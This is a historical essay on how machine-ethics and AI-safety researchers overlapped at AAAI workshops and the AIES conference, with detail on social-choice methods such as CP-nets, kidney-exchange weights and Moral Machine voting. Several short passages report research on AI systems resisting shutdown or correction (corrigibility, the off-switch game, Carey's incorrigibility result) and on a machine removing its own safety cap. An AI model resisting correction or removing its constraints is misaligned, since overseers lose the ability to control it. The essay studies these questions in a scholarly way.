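The next block had no talks on machine ethics. Manuela Veloso spoke on explaining complex systems, Brian Ziebart and Percy Liang on more reliable machine learning, Fallenstein on aligning superintelligence with human interests, and Paul Christiano on human oversight. In the last block, Stuart Russell discussed value alignment and "moral metareasoning", and Stefano Ermon and Benjamin Rubinstein covered probabilistic inference and security. Russell, Conitzer, Liang, Ermon, Rubinstein and David Parkes of Harvard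 then held a panel on which research directions were most promising for keeping AI beneficial. Conitzer was the only panellist who had given a talk that was plainly on machine ethics.

At Phoenix, safety researchers had places in the ethics sessions, but the only machine ethicists in the safety sessions were those with a safety grant. Kuipers, Bryson and Abel's group were not on the afternoon schedule.

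The published proceedings reflect even less of this mixing. As listed by rankdblp (2016), they contain 11 papers, from five of the seven morning talks and all six posters. They omit Bryson's and Walsh's talks and every afternoon talk. They include nothing by Conitzer or Rossi, the two speakers who most clearly did machine ethics with safety funding, and Russell appears only as an editor.

### New York and San Francisco

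Five months later, on 9 July 2016, a workshop in New York gave speakers more time. Michael Wooldridge, Peter Millican and Paula Boddington of Oxford and Christopher Megone of Leeds organized it, just before that year's IJCAI conference. The programme in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists a single sequence of talks, most of them about 40 minutes long, with no separate blocks for ethics and safety. Conitzer, Rossi, Russell, Bart Selman and Fisher, who had worked on verifiably ethical robots, were on the programme committee. The Future of Life Institute paid for bursaries.

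Rossi spoke on moral preferences before lunch. In the afternoon Walsh argued that the singularity may never be near, and Soares followed him with "The Value Learning Problem", on how a machine could learn what people value. Yampolskiy and Federico Pistono then described how someone might create a malevolent AI, and Wolfhart Totschnig argued that superintelligence is a political problem and not a technological one. The talks had no headings to divide them but were grouped roughly by subject, with ethics and law in the morning and very capable AI in the afternoon. But Walsh, a sceptic about the singularity, and Soares, a MIRI researcher, had well over an hour between them in front of an audience that had just heard a machine ethicist.

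The third AAAI workshop, held in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, balanced the two fields best. Walsh chaired a committee of six that included Kuipers, Bryson, Boddington and Brundage. The schedule in AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) lists an afternoon block with talks by Michael and Susan Anderson with Vincent Berenz, then by Rossi and two colleagues on representing ethical theories compactly, and then by Shabnam Ozlati and Yampolskiy on safety standards. Conitzer's team spoke next, on frameworks for moral decisions. The day ended with a panel on value alignment with Russell, Walsh, Conitzer and Matthias Scheutz, whose group worked on machines that follow norms. The panel at Phoenix had leaned heavily towards safety and reliability.

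Russell's group also returned to the subject of MIRI's "Corrigibility" there, with "The Off Switch". "Corrigibility" had looked for a utility function that would leave an agent content to let people shut it down. Russell and his colleagues instead made the robot uncertain about what people want. It can then treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence of whether it is making a mistake, which gives it a reason of its own to allow the shutdown.

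Anderson, Barták and colleagues (2017) report in *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* that the organizers kept that year's workshops to between 25 and 65 participants to encourage discussion.

### From workshop to conference

AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, launched the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), first held in February 2018. Like the workshops, it met alongside AAAI's annual meeting, and it involved many of the same people. Rossi and Conitzer sat on its five-member steering committee with Sven Koenig, who had co-edited the Phoenix proceedings. Walsh, Kuipers, Russell and Wallach reviewed papers. AIES can fairly be called the workshops' successor, although the launch announcement, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, gives a different reason for founding it. According to the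 announcement, concerns such as value alignment, biased data, regulation and lost jobs could be dealt with only by many disciplines working together.

The topics in that first call included "moral machine decision making" for machine ethicists, and "human-level AI" and "controlling AI" for safety researchers. Authors could publish only a one-page abstract, because journals in some disciplines refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. This option made the conference more attractive to economists, lawyers and philosophers, and is one sign that the organizers wanted it to be broad.

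Rossi chaired the programme for AI, Huw Price for philosophy, the lawyer Gary Marchant for law and the economist Jason Furman for jobs. Rossi had ties to both machine ethics and AI safety, and Price had ties to AI safety only. The two fields now shared the programme with law and jobs, which belonged to neither.

One session in AIES's programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), could have come from the workshops. It was on value alignment. Rossi and three colleagues presented work on preferences and ethical principles, Kuipers and Collin Johnson presented a robot that learned social norms, and a third group used moral values to choose between norms. The safety paper was Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework". CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach of Russell's group, in which a robot helps a person while learning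 what that person wants. Carey argued that such a robot might still resist correction, continuing the argument that "Corrigibility" had begun in Austin and "The Off Switch" had taken up in San Francisco. Each author spoke for ten minutes, and then all of them joined a twenty-minute panel. Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, chaired the session.

There was also a session called "Machine Ethics", but only one of its four papers, by John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, was clearly about how a machine should reason morally. The others were about the rights of service robots, the moral status of machines, and trust in medical AI.

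On its opening evening the conference held a public discussion about the coming of superhuman intelligence, the central subject of AI safety. AIES's *Panels* (2018) lists Wallach, Boddington, Furman and the computer scientist Peter Stone as panellists. None of them was from a safety organization, though Wallach and Boddington had both received money from the Future of Life Institute.

Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who each had a paper in the value alignment session, the most mixed panel of the meeting, reported on the conference in AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), an issue of an ACM newsletter. The event sold out with more than 300 people registered, making it at least four times the size of the largest AAAI workshop of the year before. They found the papers interesting but "often with little connection to each other". Kuipers did not mean this as a complaint, since the conference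 reminded him of his first IJCAI, in 1973, when AI was young and its papers were equally scattered.

Safety funders supported AIES from the start. The six sponsors in 2018 included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that aims to improve civilization's long-term chances of survival. AIES's *The Second AAAI / ACM Annual Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019) lists both again among ten sponsors. The new ones included Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. The 2018 money went towards students, invited speakers, social events and lower fees. Nothing suggests that it gave the safety funders influence over the programme, which moved away from safety while they were still sponsors.

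In 2019 Conitzer was the chair for computer science, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto for law and policy, and Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University for philosophy. The programme guide lists Andrew McAfee of MIT as a fourth chair, for the economy, but dblp's *AIES 2019* (2019) lists only the first three as editors of the proceedings. One of the four invited speakers was Anca Dragan, a co-author of "The Off Switch" and a principal investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. She spoke on how people and machines can work out a machine's objectives together, and Conitzer chaired and introduced the session.

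### Whether either group left

The table below gives rough counts of papers in each field. A paper counts as AI safety if its title concerns the control, goals or risks of advanced AI, and as machine ethics if its title concerns machines that make moral judgments or follow norms. Papers about teaching machines human values could be either, so they count towards the field their authors mostly worked in. The fourth column gives the minimum number of safety papers with at least one author who had worked at a safety organization, since it includes only known cases. The first two rows cover the published proceedings, the third covers the contributed talks on the programme, and the last two cover full talks at AIES, excluding posters and short "spotlight" presentations.

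| Meeting | Papers or talks | On AI safety | Of these, with an author at a safety organization | On machine ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2015 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Phoenix, 2016 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| San Francisco, 2017 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AIES 2018 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| AIES 2019 | 34 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Another reader might classify two or three papers in any row differently, but safety's share fell too far for that to matter, from more than a third of talks in 2015 and 2016 to about one in sixteen. One of the two safety talks in 2018, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was about the dangers of talking about AI as a race, and it shared the prize for best paper. Both of the full talks on safety in 2019 were by Hadfield, one of the chairs, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, with a third author on one of them.

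None of the people who wrote the safety papers from 2015 and 2016, including Soares, Armstrong, Taylor, Sotala, Tegmark and Yampolskiy, had a talk at AIES in 2018 or 2019. Safety remained a small part of the program, but most of the safety researchers who spoke were new to the series.

Machine ethicists stayed on longer. Winfield and Kuipers, who had papers at the early workshops, both had talks in 2018, when machine ethics peaked in the table. Its full talks fell sharply to three in 2019, but machine ethicists were better represented in the spotlights. They wrote five of the ten papers in a spotlight on "normative perspectives", on subjects such as virtuous machines and whether a bot may lie. Counting all the spotlights, they had nine of 69 papers, or 13 percent, compared with 43 percent in Austin.

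The newcomers who outnumbered both groups came mainly from AI ethics. No title from the three AAAI workshops mentions fairness or bias. In 2018 those subjects had their own session, and in 2019, 18 of the 69 titles contain a form of "fair", "bias" or "discrimination".

The foreword and keynotes are a better guide to the 2020 conference than any count. The 2017 launch announcement had listed value alignment first among the concerns that AI raised. The 2020 foreword, reproduced by Springer Professional (2020), has almost the same sentence, but its longer list leaves out value alignment and includes privacy, surveillance, inequality, power relations and "safety and security". The five keynotes listed in dblp's *AIES 2020* (2020) cover topics such as personal data, race and AI in the global South. Conitzer and Rossi were still on the steering committee, which Hadfield and Vallor had joined, according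 to AIES's *Steering Committee* (2020). Of the four editors of that year's proceedings, only Walsh had helped run the workshops.

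## Social choice as a shared technical language

Rossi, Conitzer and Walsh, who between them were involved in most of these meetings, all came from computational social choice. This field uses the tools of computer science to study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The classic case is an election, where voters rank the candidates and a voting rule picks the winner, but the voters could also be robots dividing up tasks. Rossi and Walsh had written a short book with Kristen Brent Venable on preferences in AI and social choice, and Conitzer co-edited the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*.

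This training helped researchers talk to both fields. Machine ethicists had argued for years about which moral theory a machine should follow, and a voting researcher could treat their conflicting views as inputs to a voting rule, which is designed to combine them. Safety researchers already described a machine's goals as preferences or scores over outcomes, so they could read an ethical rule in the same notation, either as a constraint that removes some outcomes or as a second ranking alongside the user's.

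Two groups, Rossi's and Conitzer's, developed this approach in the years after 2015, both with money from the Future of Life Institute. According to its grant page, the institute recommended $275,000 for Rossi's project, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*.

### Ethical rules as constraints and preferences

Rossi's group began with a position paper, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016), on people and machines that have to make decisions together. The usual method collects everyone's preferences and applies a rule to combine them, so an unethical or unsafe outcome can win if enough members of the group like it. Greene and colleagues wanted to replace the combining step with one in which preferences cannot override ethical principles.

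They proposed several kinds of constraint. A hard constraint against killing rules out every scenario in which someone dies. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, and the system may override it if a bad action still leads to good overall. A machine seldom knows exactly what its actions will cause, so they also wanted chance constraints, which cap the probability of breaking a rule. This last idea is probably the closest in the paper to safety engineering.

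A rule like "Don't kill" is easier to write down than to implement, because it doesn't specify which of a robot's arm movements would kill somebody. A machine that weighs consequences has to represent all the actions open to it, and a machine with good character has to recognise what sort of situation it is in. Greene and colleagues concluded that fully implementing any of these three approaches seems to require something like general intelligence.

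They suggested starting with a more modest approach modelled on the human brain. When people consider whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, one part of the brain produces an emotional response against pushing and another works out that pushing would save more lives. A further process then weighs the two. A machine could similarly combine simple rules with limited cost-benefit calculations and learn when to trust each. The paper also draws on Aristotle's point that a good judge must sometimes correct a law that gives a terrible result, or decide a case the law doesn't cover. It does not explain how to program this.

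The question most specific to social choice was whether a system could treat ethics as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent in the group. Existing voting rules would then work unchanged, but if ethics has one vote among five, the other four can outvote it. Rossi gave a firmer answer in her slides for a MIRI colloquium, with an example in which the moral ordering takes priority and personal preferences decide only where they are consistent with it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (2016) records that she took part in the 22-day series, held with the Future of Humanity Institute, and that the position paper won an AAAI award for innovative ideas. So Rossi took the same work to a mainstream AI conference and to the safety researchers in Berkeley within a few months.

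Voting theory needed some adapting first, because an election usually has many voters and few candidates, while a group of machines may have few voters and an enormous number of possible decisions. A decision with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 versions, which is too many for anyone to rank.

### CP-nets and the distance from an ethical ordering

Rossi's group represented preferences in a compact format called a CP-net, or conditional preference network. It stores statements such as "I prefer red wine to white if meat is served", which compares two meals that differ only in the wine. A CP-net has a set of features, each with a few possible values. An arrow runs from one feature to another if the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each feature has a table that ranks its values for every combination of values of the features it depends on.

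One outcome ranks above another if a series of single-feature changes leads from the first to the second, and each change makes the outcome worse according to the tables. The CP-net leaves a pair unranked if no such series connects them. If the arrows never form a loop, there is a single best outcome, and a program can find it quickly by choosing the best value of each feature in turn.

A CP-net can represent an ethical ordering as easily as a personal one, so the next step was to measure how far apart two CP-nets are. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* by counting the pairs of outcomes that the two rank in opposite ways and dividing by the total number of pairs. The distance ranges from 0, when the two agree completely, to 1, when one is the reverse of the other.

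For example, a self-driving taxi might have to choose a route (the main road or the street past a school) and a speed (fast or slow). The ethical ordering ranks the main road above the school street. It ranks fast above slow on the main road, where driving slowly only delays people, and slow above fast past the school. Ana also prefers the main road, but wants to go fast on either route. Ben prefers the school street because it is shorter, and his preferences about speed match the ethical ordering.

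| | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Distance from ethical ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical ordering | Main road, fast | Main road, slow | School, slow | School, fast | 0 |
| Ana | Main road, fast | Main road, slow | School, fast | School, slow | 1/6, or 0.17 |
| Ben | School, slow | School, fast | Main road, fast | Main road, slow | 4/6, or 0.67 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. Ana reverses only the pair that compares the two speeds past the school. Ben reverses all four pairs that compare a main-road trip with a school-street trip.

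Ana's distance in the table is a small approximation. Her CP-net does not determine whether she would rather go slowly on the main road or fast past the school, because the first option has the better route and the second has the better speed. The table uses the quick method of Loreggia and colleagues, which fills such gaps by comparing options one feature at a time in a fixed order, here starting with the route. Their exact method instead adds a penalty, half a point in their experiments, when only one of the two orderings ranks a pair. That method would make Ana's distance 1.5/6, or 0.25.

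The quick method matters because the number of outcomes doubles with every yes-or-no feature. With nine features, the exact calculation took about 33 seconds and the quick one took 27 milliseconds. When used to determine which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, the quick method was wrong about 9 percent of the time. These tests used only randomly generated CP-nets because real data was lacking.

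The group then used the distance to make decisions. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia 2018) describes a procedure that checks whether a person's preferences are close enough to the ethical principles. If the limit were 0.3, the taxi would act on Ana's preferences, but for Ben it would have to look for a decision that complies with the principles while staying close to what he wanted. In the group's experiments, complying with the principles did not make decisions much worse by the person's own standards. Rossi and her colleagues presented work under the same title in the value alignment session at the first AIES.

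The taxi example also shows a weakness. Ben only wants to drive slowly past a school, but Ana would speed past it, and if roadworks closed the main road, she would choose the worst of the four outcomes. She passes the test because the distance counts disagreements regardless of how serious they are. It also gives more weight to features that come early in the order, so a disagreement about the first feature alone puts the quick measure at one half or more.

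A hard constraint against driving fast past the school would serve both passengers better, letting Ben have his route and stopping Ana from speeding on it. But it would also slow the taxi down if Ana were having a heart attack. Cases like this led Greene and colleagues to want constraints that a system can override.

### Moral differences that a game tree cannot show

Conitzer's group at Duke wanted a more general approach to moral decisions, one that would not require new rules for every application. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) point out that AI research had gained a great deal from general theories such as maximising expected utility, with a better algorithm for one problem often working on many others. Moral decisions had no such theory. The group proposed two ways to develop one, either by extending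 game theory or by using machine learning to generalise from people's moral judgments.

Game theorists often draw a situation as a tree. Each branch is an action, and each end point lists what every player gains or loses. In the trust game, player 1 receives $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and hands it to player 2, who may return some. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 receives $150, and if player 2 then returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125. A purely selfish player 2 would return nothing, and a player 1 who foresaw this would give nothing. In experiments, people in both roles generally give money.

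Conitzer and colleagues argue that adjusting the payoffs to reflect players' concern for each other captures altruism but misses betrayal. Whether player 2 ought to care about player 1's money depends on what she has just done for him, so an analyst has to work out what he owes her while solving the game.

Conitzer had worked on a method for this in 2008 with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain. The talk slides by Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with two drivers and a parking spot. Player 1 can wait where she is, with a payoff of 3 for her and 0 for Player 2, or move aside. If she moves aside, Player 2 can drive past (4 for her, 1 for him) or steal the spot (0 for her, 3 for him). If both players are selfish, she waits because she expects him to steal the spot.

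The method takes that selfish solution as a baseline. It changes player 2's preferences so that he wants her to get at least the 3 she would have had, provided he still gets at least his 0. Then it solves the game again. He now prefers driving past to stealing, so she can safely move aside and both do better. The method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened.

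Some moral differences are not represented in the game tree. For example, a runaway train is about to kill player 2, and player 1 can switch it to a track where it will kill player 3. Doing nothing gives the three players payoffs of 0, −100 and 0, and switching gives 0, 0 and −100. If players 2 and 3 swap numbers, the two branches swap places and the tree is otherwise unchanged. The labels "do nothing" and "switch" are there for human readers and are not formally part of the game. Many people think that killing someone is worse than allowing a death, but a rule that uses only the tree cannot make that distinction.

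Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision point as "passive", which handles the train case. The slides then use the same structure for a doctor who can save either her own patient or someone else's. The passive label doesn't help here, because she acts either way, so the tree would also need to record who has a duty to whom. If it mattered that one player was a convicted criminal, the tree would need another addition. Each addition is reasonable, but as they accumulate, the moral judgment comes to depend mostly on them and less on the tree's original structure.

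The machine learning approach starts from a list of morally relevant features drawn from philosophy and psychology, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Researchers use these features to describe cases, people judge the cases, and a program learns to predict how they would judge new ones. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that when people disagree, a system could combine models of several people's values by voting, or rely only on the values that everyone shares.

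They also saw that this approach depends on what the program is for. People answer the same dilemma differently when the wording or even the order of the questions changes. A program should reproduce these effects if it is meant to predict human judgments, but not if it is meant to make coherent ones.

### Survey answers as weights in a kidney exchange

The Duke group tried the learning approach on kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing living donor but cannot use that donor's kidney. Two such patients can swap donors, and longer cycles are possible. All the operations in a cycle must happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. This usually limits a cycle to between two and four pairs. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands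 use algorithms, and committees often decide which patients get extra weight.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked whether survey answers could supply those weights, which they wanted only for breaking ties. A tie arises, for example, when one patient with blood type A has a type B donor and two patients with type B have type A donors. The first patient can swap donors with only one of the other two, so one of those two must go without a kidney. A standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily.

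The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four patient characteristics that ought to count and four that ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. The figures were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three because the next characteristic, having dependents, had only 18 mentions in favour. They admit that using age as an example in the instructions probably raised its total.

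They then gave each characteristic two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people, also from Mechanical Turk, chose who should get the kidney in each pair, making 8,092 comparisons.

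People chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 percent of the comparisons that included this profile, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 percent of those that included that one. They penalized drinking more than cancer, perhaps because they saw drinking as a choice.

The Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a weight for each profile. The probability that a respondent prefers profile *i* to profile *j* is *i*'s weight divided by the sum of both weights. The best profile had a weight of 1, and the worst had 0.003. The same patient as in the best profile, but with cancer, had a weight of 0.236, so a random respondent would prefer the patient without cancer with probability 1/1.236, or 81 percent.

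Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each characteristic contributes separately to the score. In the published table, this version ranks three pairs of profiles in the opposite order from the first version. At least part of this difference looks like an error in the table. The score for a patient with two drawbacks should be the product of the scores for each drawback alone, but the printed numbers don't fit this rule. They would fit if the entries in all three pairs were swapped, and both versions would then give the same ranking. They would also fit if only one pair were swapped, but the two versions would then differ on whether drinking or cancer counts for more. The simulations used the first version, so the problem does not affect them.

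The adapted algorithm runs twice. The first run ignores personal characteristics and finds the largest number of patients who can be matched. Among the solutions that match that many patients, the second run picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight, so the algorithm never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient.

The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. Both algorithms matched about 61.7 percent of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about the same rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom profile. The tie-breaking almost entirely affected pairs that were already hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, because most other pairs found a match with either algorithm.

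If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, the weights do not establish that helping the young patient is worth nine times as much. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) called this arguably the main limitation of the kidney study.

Freedman and colleagues had tested something close to it. They replaced the weights with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. The two sets of weights can disagree in principle. In a tie between helping two patients with the best and worst profiles and helping two patients with the second-best profile, the original weights favour the first option (1.003 to 0.472) and the nearly equal ones favour the second (1.998 to 1.993). Such ties seem to have been too rare in the simulations to affect the results much.

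Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights on real patients. They write that a real exchange would need finer categories, expert advice, and a say for patients, donors and surgeons.

### A vote among models of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and MIT, built a similar but larger system. They credit Greene and colleagues with first connecting computational social choice to ethical decisions, and they implement the Duke group's suggestion that models of people should vote. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each session has 13 dilemmas with two options each. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

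The system describes each option by 23 features. They include whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and how many characters of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs, would die.

The second step, after collecting the data, is to build a model of each voter. The model gives every feature a weight, and an option's score is the weighted sum of its features plus random noise. If β stands for a voter's weights and x and z for the features of two options, the probability that the voter prefers x is Φ(β · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one half when the two weighted sums are equal and 84 percent when the sum for x is higher by 1. The program finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

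The third step averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters, because a car about to crash has no time to consult them one by one. In the fourth step, the car on the road uses the average weights to score each option and chooses the one with the highest score. The designers intend the method only for cases in which every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

The paper's main theorem is meant to justify the fourth step, which does not look much like a vote. Different voting rules often produce different winners. Plurality counts only first places, while Borda gives points based on every position in a ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their model the option with the highest average score wins, or at least ties for first, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's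 ranking. Most common rules meet these conditions, so the designers do not have to choose among them.

Averaging settles much of the result before the fourth step, which starts from one set of weights for the whole of society and treats all remaining disagreement as random noise around it. Averaging can also give a different winner from a vote. Suppose two voters each put a weight of 1 on sparing the passengers and a third puts a weight of 3 on sparing the pedestrians. The average favours the pedestrians by 1/3. In a vote, the first two would each choose the passengers 84 percent of the time and the third almost never would, so the passengers would win with 56 percent. A large weight in this model reflects how consistently a person answered, so averaging gives consistent voters more influence.

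In 3,000 test cases, the researchers compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so averaging rarely changed the outcome on this data.

These percentages don't measure whether each person's model was accurate. Each person made about 14 choices on average, and each model has 23 weights to learn. In a simulation with simpler voters, 30 choices per voter led to the correct group decision 84.3 percent of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4 percent.

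Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. They also cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters somewhat resemble one another. In another project, with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, many voters answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy.

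### Popular errors, and who picks the features and voters

Even a perfect model of public opinion would not show that the public is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the Moral Machine experiment set out to describe people's preferences, and that some of the same researchers then used the results to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the website's original purpose was to understand how people decide, and that their own work began when they realised the data could be used for more. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) also objects to their claim that their system can make "credible" decisions, arguing that a decision can be credible without being ethical.

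Their defence is that nobody has a better standard. Ethicists have debated the correct principles for centuries without agreeing, and a car with failed brakes has to do something. I find this persuasive when a machine must choose and the law leaves the choice open. It is weaker for the kidney exchange, where an arbitrary tie-break or a lottery can be used without anyone deciding whose life matters more.

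Conitzer and colleagues argue that a machine trained on human judgments might be more moral than any individual, because people's separate mistakes cancel out when the system combines their views. They are responding to the worry that such a machine can never be more moral than humans. They add that machine learning might find general principles that people had not noticed, which people could then use to improve their own moral intuitions.

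The first of these replies depends on the kind of mistakes people make. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further. Shared errors of this kind were behind Conitzer's worry about machines that fix present-day morals in place.

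Freedman and colleagues try to limit the damage by leaving out features that most people think should not count. A program that never sees a patient's race cannot learn to use it directly, though they accept that subtler bias may remain. The approach relies on people rejecting a prejudice when asked about it in general, even if it affects their judgment of particular cases. People often do, but a society that openly endorsed the prejudice would vote to include the feature.

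Someone also has to decide how to choose the features. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* argues that omitting race and ethnicity from a model of people's values is itself an ethical choice, and that the result is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor grounded in ethics. The kidney survey has a similar difficulty. Its first filter kept any characteristic that more people wanted to include than to exclude, and criminal record passed by 9 to 4. It was left out only because the researchers kept just the three most popular characteristics. Freedman and colleagues say that perhaps 30 of the 100 participants would have supported it if asked directly.

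Noothigattu and colleagues describe their method as a hybrid of the top-down and bottom-up approaches that Allen, Wallach and Smit had distinguished. The list of features relies on a little moral theory, and the rest is learned. They accept that the list is contentious, since it lets gender and profession affect who dies but leaves out the probability and degree of harm.

The choice of voters matters just as much. The people who compared kidney patients were between 19 and 70 years old, with an average age of 37, and one of their main decisions was whether a 30-year-old should come before a 70-year-old. Visitors to the Moral Machine website volunteered to judge dilemmas about car crashes, and nobody had selected them to represent the people such cars might hit.

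Both groups answer that other people could vote instead. The food charity's voters were its donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the work and had a stake in the result. Freedman and colleagues would like a similar group to vote on kidney allocation but are unsure what mix of people it should include, because medical training does not obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

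Better-chosen voters may still disagree, and a single set of weights hides their disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) later reused the Duke survey data to address these differences in preferences. The same problem arose on a much larger scale with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs.

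### What would carry over to a highly capable system

The kidney program can only choose among sets of swaps, so it cannot recruit donors, mislead a surgeon or stop the hospital from replacing it. The researchers therefore had no need to ask whether it would accept correction. MIRI's "Corrigibility" and Berkeley's "The Off Switch" addressed that question. A better way of combining moral judgments improves a machine's ranking of outcomes, but it does not by itself make the machine let people correct that ranking.

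These methods also need somebody to list in advance the options, or at least the features that describe them. This works for swaps and for a car with failed brakes. A much more capable system might find options that no survey respondent had imagined, and the learned weights would still score them. Noothigattu and colleagues' model adds up an option's weighted features, so its score for a strange option would show no more uncertainty than its score for a familiar one.

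Choosing the highest-scoring option then becomes risky, because the model may have badly overrated it. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit the harm from such errors, and the voting work offers a way to make them rarer. The two approaches would combine naturally.

Freedman and colleagues were aware of some of this. They warn that a computer told to minimise harm might conclude that killing all humans would do so in the long run. They use this as an argument against programming a machine with a simple principle, but a learned principle could go wrong in the same way if it failed to carry over to new situations. They say the training data would have to be large and varied enough to teach real moral principles rather than surface features. They add that a machine judging a broad range of cases would need a common-sense understanding of the world, which AI systems then lacked. They recommend their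 method for constrained domains where it is clear which features matter.

Noothigattu and colleagues instead planned to extend their system by adding ethical and legal principles over time, beginning with simple settings where people could state them precisely. The principles would not have to cover every case, because the system could fall back on the public's choice where none applied. This resembles Rossi's scheme, in which the moral ordering comes first and preferences settle what it leaves open.

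The hard constraints and chance constraints of Greene and colleagues come closest, of the ideas in these papers, to limiting a powerful machine, because they rule out certain outcomes or cap their probability no matter how strongly anyone prefers them. But a cap on the probability of killing someone is only as accurate as the machine's estimate of that probability, and a machine that can rewrite its own program could remove the cap.

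## Ethicists who advised safety organizations

While Rossi's and Conitzer's groups offered safety researchers methods that anyone can test, other ethicists offered advice, which is harder to trace because it is usually given in conversation. Wendell Wallach advised as an outsider who brought people together for workshops, and others joined the advisory boards of safety institutes. By 2019, a philosopher could also advise a company building advanced AI while working for it.

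### Wallach's workshops

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss the safety of advanced AI. Wallach attended and noticed that few people there worked in machine ethics or in resilience engineering, the study of how complex systems cope with failures. This was why he proposed his workshops. Wallach, Gomes and colleagues suggest in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* that the organizers either knew little about these fields' work on safety or did not think it a high priority. At the meeting the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research, and Wallach, Russell and Selman applied for some of it. Their grant was about an eighth of the $1.5 million that the institute recommended in the same round for a research centre under Nick Bostrom.

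Wallach chaired the meetings with Russell, Selman and the lawyer Gary Marchant. There were three, each lasting two days, with 20 to 25 participants. At the first, in April 2016, engineers, philosophers and people from bodies such as the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum told one another what they were working on. The second, at the end of October 2016, was about value alignment and machine ethics. Wallach scheduled the third for April 2018 and gave it to practical near-term problems whose solutions might later help people control more advanced systems. (The project's report has the series starting in autumn 2015, but Wallach's slides and an interview from the time both give April 2016.)

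In that interview, for Davey's *Silo Busting in AI Research* (2016), Wallach said he had hoped the participants would see that "they weren't all reinventing the wheel". At the second workshop, some people thought value alignment was close to a solution and others doubted that anyone could solve it. Wallach observed that social scientists and philosophers "tend to overplay the difficulties" and that computer scientists tend to underplay them. Both habits are understandable, since philosophers learn to look for cases in which a principle fails and engineers learn to get something working and then improve it. In the 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, he said friction also arises because people dismiss ethicists who cannot give them a definite answer or an algorithm for reaching one.

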